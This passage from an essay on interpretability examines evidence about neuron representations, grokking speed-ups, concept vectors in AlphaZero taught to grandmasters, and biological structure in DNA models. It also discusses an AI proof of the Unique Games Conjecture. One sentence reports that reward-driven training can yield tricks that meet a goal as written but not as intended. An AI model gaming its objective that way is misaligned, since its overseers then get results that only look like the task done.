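Recent work on neurons suggests the same. Cammarata thinks that most neurons in large language models have one main function. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to summarize. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

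These results are evidence against entanglement but are much less informative about fracture. A model could have one group of easily understood neurons for counting pencils and another for counting chickens, and its concept of counting would still be split in two. Shone and Dunlap also found that models recall facts by several routes, and that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. The routes might be redundant, or each might add something useful.

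Counting active neurons also doesn't show whether a model's knowledge is fragmented. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to the Goodfire work, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. The larger model may need more neurons because it has learned more, because its knowledge is more fragmented, or both.

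Sheppard and colleagues suggest that large models are unified on topics with plenty of training data and fractured on the rest. This would reconcile much of the evidence and fits the prediction that fracture is worst at the frontier of knowledge. AI proofs of open problems seem to count against that prediction, although a model might find a new proof by combining ideas that its training data covers well.

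### Rewarding regular patterns

In November 2026, Sheppard and colleagues, whose team includes two of the hypothesis's original proposers, presented a way to encourage orderly structure during ordinary training. They add an autoencoder, which they call a unified factored organizer, to compress and restore part of the main network's activity. The main network then has to reduce

task error + λ × average of (r − r̂)²

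where r is a list of its activations, r̂ is the autoencoder's copy, and λ sets how much the copy's errors count. In one version, r contains a single neuron's activations for many inputs. In another, it contains a whole layer's activations for one input. The method rescales the activations before copying them, so the main network can't lower the penalty just by making them smaller.

If the autoencoder learned to copy everything, its errors would be too small to change the main network much. The researchers therefore train the autoencoder only on the activations it already copies best. The main network then has to make its activations more regular to reduce the errors on the rest.

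The team tried the penalty on the Picbreeder butterfly. Most hidden patterns were irregular without it, while more were symmetric with it and some showed recognisable parts of the butterfly. The quality varied with the random starting weights, and the butterflies in the paper's main comparison had slightly less accurate bodies. One of these networks also had many near-duplicates of the same regular patterns. That is an odd result for a method meant to produce unified representations, because the team counts duplication as part of fracture, and regular patterns can still duplicate one another.

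The team tested the new method numerically on grokking, the delayed generalisation that Power's team found in modular arithmetic. They trained a small transformer on half of the 9,312 division problems modulo 97 and counted the steps until it got at least 99% of the other half right. With weight decay alone, the median over eight runs was 98,000 steps. The fastest version of the new method needed 8,000, about a twelfth as many.

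The table gives the median number of steps for each version, all with weight decay. The method can also compress attention weights, which determine how much the network uses each token.

| What the autoencoder copies | Trained on its best copies | Trained on everything | Never trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attention weight, many problems | 8,000 | 38,000 | Only one of eight runs succeeded |
| One neuron, many problems | 48,000 | 79,000 | 92,000 |
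| A layer's attention weights, one problem | 13,000 | 41,000 | 33,000 |
| A layer's neurons, one problem | 31,000 | 59,000 | 41,000 |

Training the autoencoder selectively worked best in every row, which is good evidence that selective training matters. But for whole layers, even an autoencoder with fixed random weights made learning two to three times faster than weight decay alone, so some of the benefit must come from forcing activity through a narrow bottleneck, whether or not the autoencoder has learned any regularities. The version closest to the Picbreeder images, which makes each neuron's pattern regular, only halved the number of steps.

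The figure of 12 also depends on the baseline. The team chose a strength of weight decay that reliably led to grokking after about 100,000 steps, and tuned its own method by trial and error. Each step also takes more computing because a second network must be trained, so the saving in computing is smaller than the saving in steps. Without weight decay, the median fell from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, but two of the eight runs with the fastest version never reached 99%.

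These experiments show that penalising irregular activity can make a network generalise much sooner on a small arithmetic task, but not that fracture caused the original delay. Another method, cited in the same paper, speeds up grokking by amplifying slow changes in the training signal, without rewarding regular representations.

The experiments also provide little evidence about creativity. With weight decay alone, all eight networks eventually solved the unseen problems too, so the penalty changed how soon they could answer but not which answers they could give. Sheppard and colleagues expect benefits for creativity, but their evidence so far concerns learning speed and the appearance of hidden patterns. They could begin to test for those benefits by varying single weights in the more regular butterfly networks to see whether both wings change together, as they do in the bred one.

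## Concepts from chess and science models that are new to people

A network can solve a sum or write a couplet that is new to it, but people learn little from either. Occasionally a program finds something that experts hadn't thought of. The usual example is AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which was surprising and exceptionally strong. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that ideas from game-playing programs have since changed how experts approach these games. It also warns that the same kind of training, which rewards whatever works, can produce tricks that satisfy a goal as written but not as intended.

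A chess model can play a strong move without explaining the idea behind it. If the idea corresponded to a direction in the model's representation space, researchers could find that direction, collect other positions where the idea applies and use them to teach people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this with AlphaZero's chess in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), gives more detail on how four grandmasters studied what the team had found.

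### From a plan to a vector

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. A search program uses these numbers to explore continuations and choose a move. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already shown that probes can predict many human chess concepts from the network's activations, although AlphaZero never saw a human game. But these probes, like those of Lomasov and colleagues, need labelled examples, which nobody can provide for a concept that people don't have.

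Schut's team used the search instead of labels. For each position, the search produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. Let zₜ⁺ be the network's activation vector at step t of the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ the vector at the same step of a rejected one. The team looked for a concept vector v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t ≤ T

where T is the length of the line and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping that sum small pushes most entries to zero. This is a convex optimisation problem, which means that standard software can find the best solution without getting stuck at a worse one. If the point of a plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality runs the other way. The team also added rejected lines that branch off later in the plan, to narrow down the possible vectors.

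A v of all zeros satisfies every inequality in the formula as written, but it is useless. Requiring the left side to exceed the right by at least some margin, such as 1, rules this out. Suppose the preferred line gives the vectors (3, 1) and (4, 1), and the rejected line gives (1, 1) and (2, 3). With a margin of 1, the smallest solution is (0.5, 0). It depends only on the first number in each vector, which is always higher on the preferred line.

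In each of the two layers the team searched, a real vector has 16,384 numbers, but comparing a ten-step plan with five rejected lines gives only about 50 inequalities. Some v will nearly always satisfy them all, just as the probe could fit the coin tosses, so the team had to test each vector on other positions.

In their preprint, Schut and colleagues describe a test in which they amplified a known concept inside the network to check its effect on play. They report that their method finds good vectors for known concepts from little data. Their main evidence for the new concepts comes from teaching.

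### Teaching a weaker network

For each vector v, the team collected positions, called the concept's prototypes, where v separates the preferred line from a rejected one at every step. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training, that chose the same move as the finished network on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. The team trained the student to copy the finished network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

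Students learned the surviving concepts quickly. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level on unseen prototypes that would have taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. They also learned faster from prototypes than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

However, students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did. The prototypes may therefore be good training material in general, whether or not they share one idea. The paper remarks that a random vector would lead to no improvement, but the comparison in its main results uses random positions. A better test of whether v matters would be to use random vectors to choose prototypes from the same pool of difficult positions.

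### A score for novelty

People may already know a concept that is teachable. To find advanced concepts, Schut's team started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. They then ran AlphaZero's games and games between grandmasters through AlphaZero's network to compare them.

Their first comparison used rank, the number of independent directions that a set of vectors fills. In layer 19, the vectors from AlphaZero's games had rank 8,269 and those from human games had rank 7,857, so AlphaZero's games must fill at least 412 directions that the human games don't. At the input, the ranks were 728 for AlphaZero and 730 for people, and the team concludes that the difference in layer 19 doesn't come from AlphaZero's games having more varied positions.

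That conclusion is premature, because equal ranks at the input don't guarantee equally varied positions. Suppose a layer turns a number x into (max(0, x), max(0, −x)). The inputs 1, 2 and 3 have rank 1, and so do the inputs −1, 1 and 2. The layer turns the first set into (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), which have rank 1, and the second into (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 0), which have rank 2. AlphaZero's games could likewise produce a higher rank just because they reach different positions. Games between other chess programs would be a useful comparison, since they too contain positions that people rarely reach.

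The second comparison scores each concept separately. Let u₁ʰ, …, uₖʰ be k basis vectors calculated from the human games, and u₁ᵃ, …, uₖᵃ the same number from AlphaZero's. The score is

novelty = min ‖v − Σᵢ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min ‖v − Σᵢ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖²

where each minimum is over the coefficients βᵢ or γᵢ. The first term is the error that remains after rebuilding v as well as possible from the human directions, and the second is the error with AlphaZero's directions. The team kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried. This removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

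A concept is "novel" here if directions from human games, as AlphaZero's network encodes them, reproduce its vector less well than directions from AlphaZero's games do. People may already know a concept that meets this definition, since grandmasters know ideas that they rarely play, perhaps because they think them bad or too hard to carry out against a clock.

The score also depends on the choice of coordinates, as many measurements of distance and angle do. Suppose human games vary only along the first axis, AlphaZero's vary only along the second, and v is (0.2, 1). The error is 1 for the human games and 0.04 for AlphaZero's, so the novelty score is 0.96. If the second axis is stretched by a factor of ten and the surrounding layers compensate, the network plays exactly as before, but v has to become (0.2, 0.1) to pick out the same positions. The errors are then 0.01 and 0.04, the score is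 −0.03, and the filter rejects the concept. The real scores use the coordinates that training happened to produce, so a useful check would be to count how many concepts still pass the filter after a reasonable change of scale.

### What the grandmasters learned

All four participants were current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any label or description of the concepts, and finally attempted new puzzles from the same concepts. The choice of which puzzles came first was random. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

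The preprint gives the scores as percentages, and the journal version gives counts.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Gain in puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |

The journal gives the last score as 7 of 15, but 7 of 16 fits both the preprint's 44% and the journal's reported gain of 6 percentage points. Either way, the fourth grandmaster improved by one puzzle. Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24.

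The first grandmaster's result is the hardest to explain by chance. If the five correct answers were distributed at random among the 24 puzzles, all five would fall in the second dozen less than 2% of the time. Each of the other three gains, taken alone, could easily be luck.

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two. The journal version reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The average is right (11 extra puzzles over 13 concepts), but the standard error looks too small. For eight rises, three ties and two falls that add up to 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3. With an error of 0.3, the gain would still pass the usual significance test, but by a much smaller margin. That test also treats the 13 concepts as independent, although each grandmaster worked on several of them.

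The bigger problem is that no grandmaster studied anything else for comparison. They might have learned to look for strange moves from AlphaZero's solutions to any set of strange positions. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility and argue that players this strong already search for non-obvious ideas. That may be true in general, but a world champion who has just missed all 12 puzzles has good reason to try a different approach.

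A fairer experiment would teach half of the players concept A and the other half concept B, then test everyone on both. If the first group improved mainly on A and the second mainly on B, a general readiness to play odd moves couldn't explain the difference. In the actual study, each grandmaster worked on different concepts, so the results can't show whether a player improved more because the concepts were easier or because the player learned faster. The team calls the study a proof of concept, which seems about right.

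### A queen for a pawn move

One of the puzzles shows the kind of idea the grandmasters were learning. White can put a bishop on the square e3 immediately, a natural developing move and the grandmaster's choice. AlphaZero puts it on g5 first, Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The detour leaves Black's king weaker because the pawn is now on h6. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, traditionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six in total and still have the better position, whereas White would be losing without the pawn on h6.

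In a second puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes another quiet move that prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice. The grandmaster called the move "useful" but the plan "not natural". The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas. According to Schut and colleagues, combining them in these positions is new, which would make this combinational creativity in Boden's sense. They also admit that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. A graph of related concepts links the vector to gaining space and recapturing pieces, but both are too general to identify the idea. So the team has some evidence that people can learn from the vector's examples, but no clear account of what the vector represents.

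### The network or the search?

AlphaZero's moves depend on its search as well as its network, so a direction in the network might not explain them. The team fitted each v after the search had selected a line. The search might have selected that line because of a specific sequence of captures twelve moves ahead, while v measures something that is only correlated with it, such as how active White's pieces are. In that case, v would describe good plans without being the reason AlphaZero finds them.

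The teaching test partly answers this worry. Students learned to copy the finished network's move probabilities without search, so the network itself must contain at least some of the knowledge that is useful for these positions. But v might not be how the network stores or uses that knowledge.

Researchers could test the concept's role by removing the component along v from the network's activations and running the search again. If AlphaZero stopped finding the detour to g5, but still found it when they removed equally large components along random directions, that would be some evidence that the concept helps explain the move. They could also give the search more time after removing v. If it then found the move, the concept would speed up the search but not be necessary for finding the move. AlphaGo also combined networks with a search, so the same question applies to move 37.

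An explanation of a program's move could help a player improve even if it is wrong about how the program found the move. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) explains in ordinary language why a program prefers one move to another, using ideas such as restricted pieces. It judges an idea by how well it separates good positions from bad ones in continuations that weren't used to fit it, and expressly does not require the idea to reproduce the program's reasoning. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) instead tries to follow the reasoning inside a chess network, which is closer to what explaining novelty requires.

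### Bacteria in a genome model

Researchers studying science models need another way to check whether a structure in a network reflects anything real, because they can't play a position out to see who wins, as they could in chess. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) describes a language model for DNA, trained on genomes from all domains of life. In Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025), Pearce, Simon and colleagues asked whether the model's activation vectors reflect how closely species are related.

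The researchers sampled random stretches of DNA, each 4,000 letters long, from more than 2,400 species of bacteria. For each species, they averaged the model's vectors from layer 24 of 32. Random sampling matters because vectors for the same gene in two related species would be similar whatever the model had learned. They then linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route through these links between every pair of species. The routes tended to be longer for more distant relatives, except among the most distant pairs, nearly all of which involved one unusual order of bacteria without cell walls.

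They also fitted a flat, ten-dimensional version. A matrix W and a constant b turn a species' average vector x into

z = W(x − b)

and the predicted evolutionary distance between two species is a constant times the angle between their z vectors. The predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the accepted distances for the species used in fitting, and about 0.9 for whole branches of the tree that the team had held back. The second figure is the more important one. W has tens of thousands of adjustable numbers, so a close fit to the first group is not very surprising.

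*(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026), an independent replication attempt, found the same pattern, but much weaker. The correlation was 0.38 instead of 0.78 for routes through neighbours, and 0.50 instead of 0.98 for the flat version. The project took less than a week on one graphics processor, and its species came from three chunks of Evo 2's training data, which may have covered the tree less evenly. The paper attributes part of the gap to Goodfire having tested on held-out species, but Goodfire's 0.98 was also for species used in fitting. The relationship is probably real, but its strength seems to depend heavily on the choice of species.

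It's less clear that Evo 2 represents evolutionary history. Related bacteria also have similar DNA composition, such as the share of letters that are G or C. Goodfire found that a standard statistical model could predict a species' place in the ten-dimensional space from how often combinations of up to four letters appear in its DNA, with a correlation of about 0.9. Evo 2 may therefore represent composition, which helps it predict the next letter, and the tree may appear because related species have similar composition. Distantly related species with similar composition would help separate the two explanations, since Evo 2 would put them close together if it were representing composition.

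None of this is new to biologists, since the team used the accepted tree to fit W and to judge the result. The study shows that a network can organise species in a way that partly matches existing knowledge. To learn something new, researchers would have to check the mismatches, such as a species that Evo 2 places far from its supposed relatives, against evidence that wasn't in the model's training data. Goodfire's later overview refers to the "entire tree of life", but the study covers only bacteria.

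### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) describes a finding that is more plausibly new to people. It studies Pleiades, a model with 7 billion weights that the company Prima Mente trained on DNA and methylation, chemical marks that affect how cells use their genes. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* reports that the model can help detect Alzheimer's from DNA fragments in blood, and Goodfire wanted to know what signals in those fragments the model was using.

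Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, so the researchers expected that to be the main signal. Using probes, they could decode both methylation and fragment length from the last layer. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and estimated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

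They tested the idea with a much simpler model that never uses Pleiades. They started with 2,478 candidates, made up of seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome. They kept the 11 that were consistently useful in data from 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's, and tested the resulting formula on 25 people from another study. It scored 0.78, where guessing would score 0.5. Similar formulas based on methylation or on the type of cell the DNA came from scored 0.55 and 0.54. Combining all three gave 0.84.

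The test on a second group is good evidence that the fragment length result isn't specific to the first, since the two groups differed in age, method of diagnosis and possibly laboratory handling. But 25 people is a very small sample. The 95% confidence interval is 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation, so it isn't certain that fragment length is the better predictor. The formula scored 0.51 on Parkinson's disease data, which suggests that it doesn't detect just any brain disease. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease.

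Researchers already use fragment lengths to look for cancer. Goodfire claims that no published work had applied them systematically to Alzheimer's, but this could turn out to be wrong. If the claim holds, the new idea is to use a familiar kind of measurement for a different disease, which is conceptually modest but could be valuable to patients.

The geometry contributed less than Goodfire's later description of the biomarkers as a "clean curve" suggests. A PCA map showed the fragments in a U shape, ordered by length. But PCA tends to bend any smoothly varying quantity into such a curve, and the researchers already suspected that length mattered before they drew the map. They also found that the curve bends unusually at some lengths with known biological meaning, including 167 letters, the length of DNA that wraps around one protein spool plus a linking piece. The article first reports that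 the curve bends least near 167 and later that it bends most there. The researchers identified fragment length mainly through the nine features, and the curve at most helped them choose the cut-off lengths.

Researchers learned something new by asking what Pleiades relied on to make its diagnoses, which were not new ideas in themselves. They could then test what they learned without understanding the rest of the network. Schut's team had a harder task because the concepts in AlphaZero had no names, whereas the length of a DNA fragment is a familiar quantity that researchers can measure.

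### A proof with a new construction

Mathematics offers a much clearer case of an output that is new to people. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). The conjecture concerns puzzles with many unknowns and rules that each connect two of them. In one version, every unknown is a whole number from 0 to p − 1, and a typical rule is

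x₂ − x₁ = 3 (mod p)

Once you know x₁, this rule leaves only one choice for x₂, which is why the games are called unique. If all the rules can hold at once, the puzzle is easy to solve by guessing x₁, following the rules from one unknown to the next, and trying another guess if they clash. If only 99% of the rules can hold at once, following a rule that should be broken can make all the values after it wrong. The conjecture implies that, for large enough p, telling such a puzzle from one where no more than 1% of the rules can hold at once is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

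The result implies that for many optimisation problems beyond these puzzles, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is NP-hard. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. OpenAI also released a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs, so its correctness doesn't depend on taste or on a sample of four experts. The proof is new, correct and valuable, and fits Boden's definition of H-creativity better than the other examples here.

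All of this evidence comes from the proof itself, not from activation vectors. People can also learn the construction by reading it, without a concept vector or a set of puzzles. A geometric explanation would have to show why the model arrived at this construction rather than one of the many approaches that fail.

Researchers might look for one by adapting the chess method. They could take successful and failed attempts that begin in the same way, compare the activations where the attempts diverge, and search for a direction that separates them. They would then need to suppress that direction in new attempts and see whether the model stopped finding the construction but could still do other mathematics of similar difficulty. If the system had produced many attempts and kept only those that passed a checker, they would also need to measure how much of the success came from that selection.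 The experiment would require a model from before the proof's release, because later models may have the construction in their training data.
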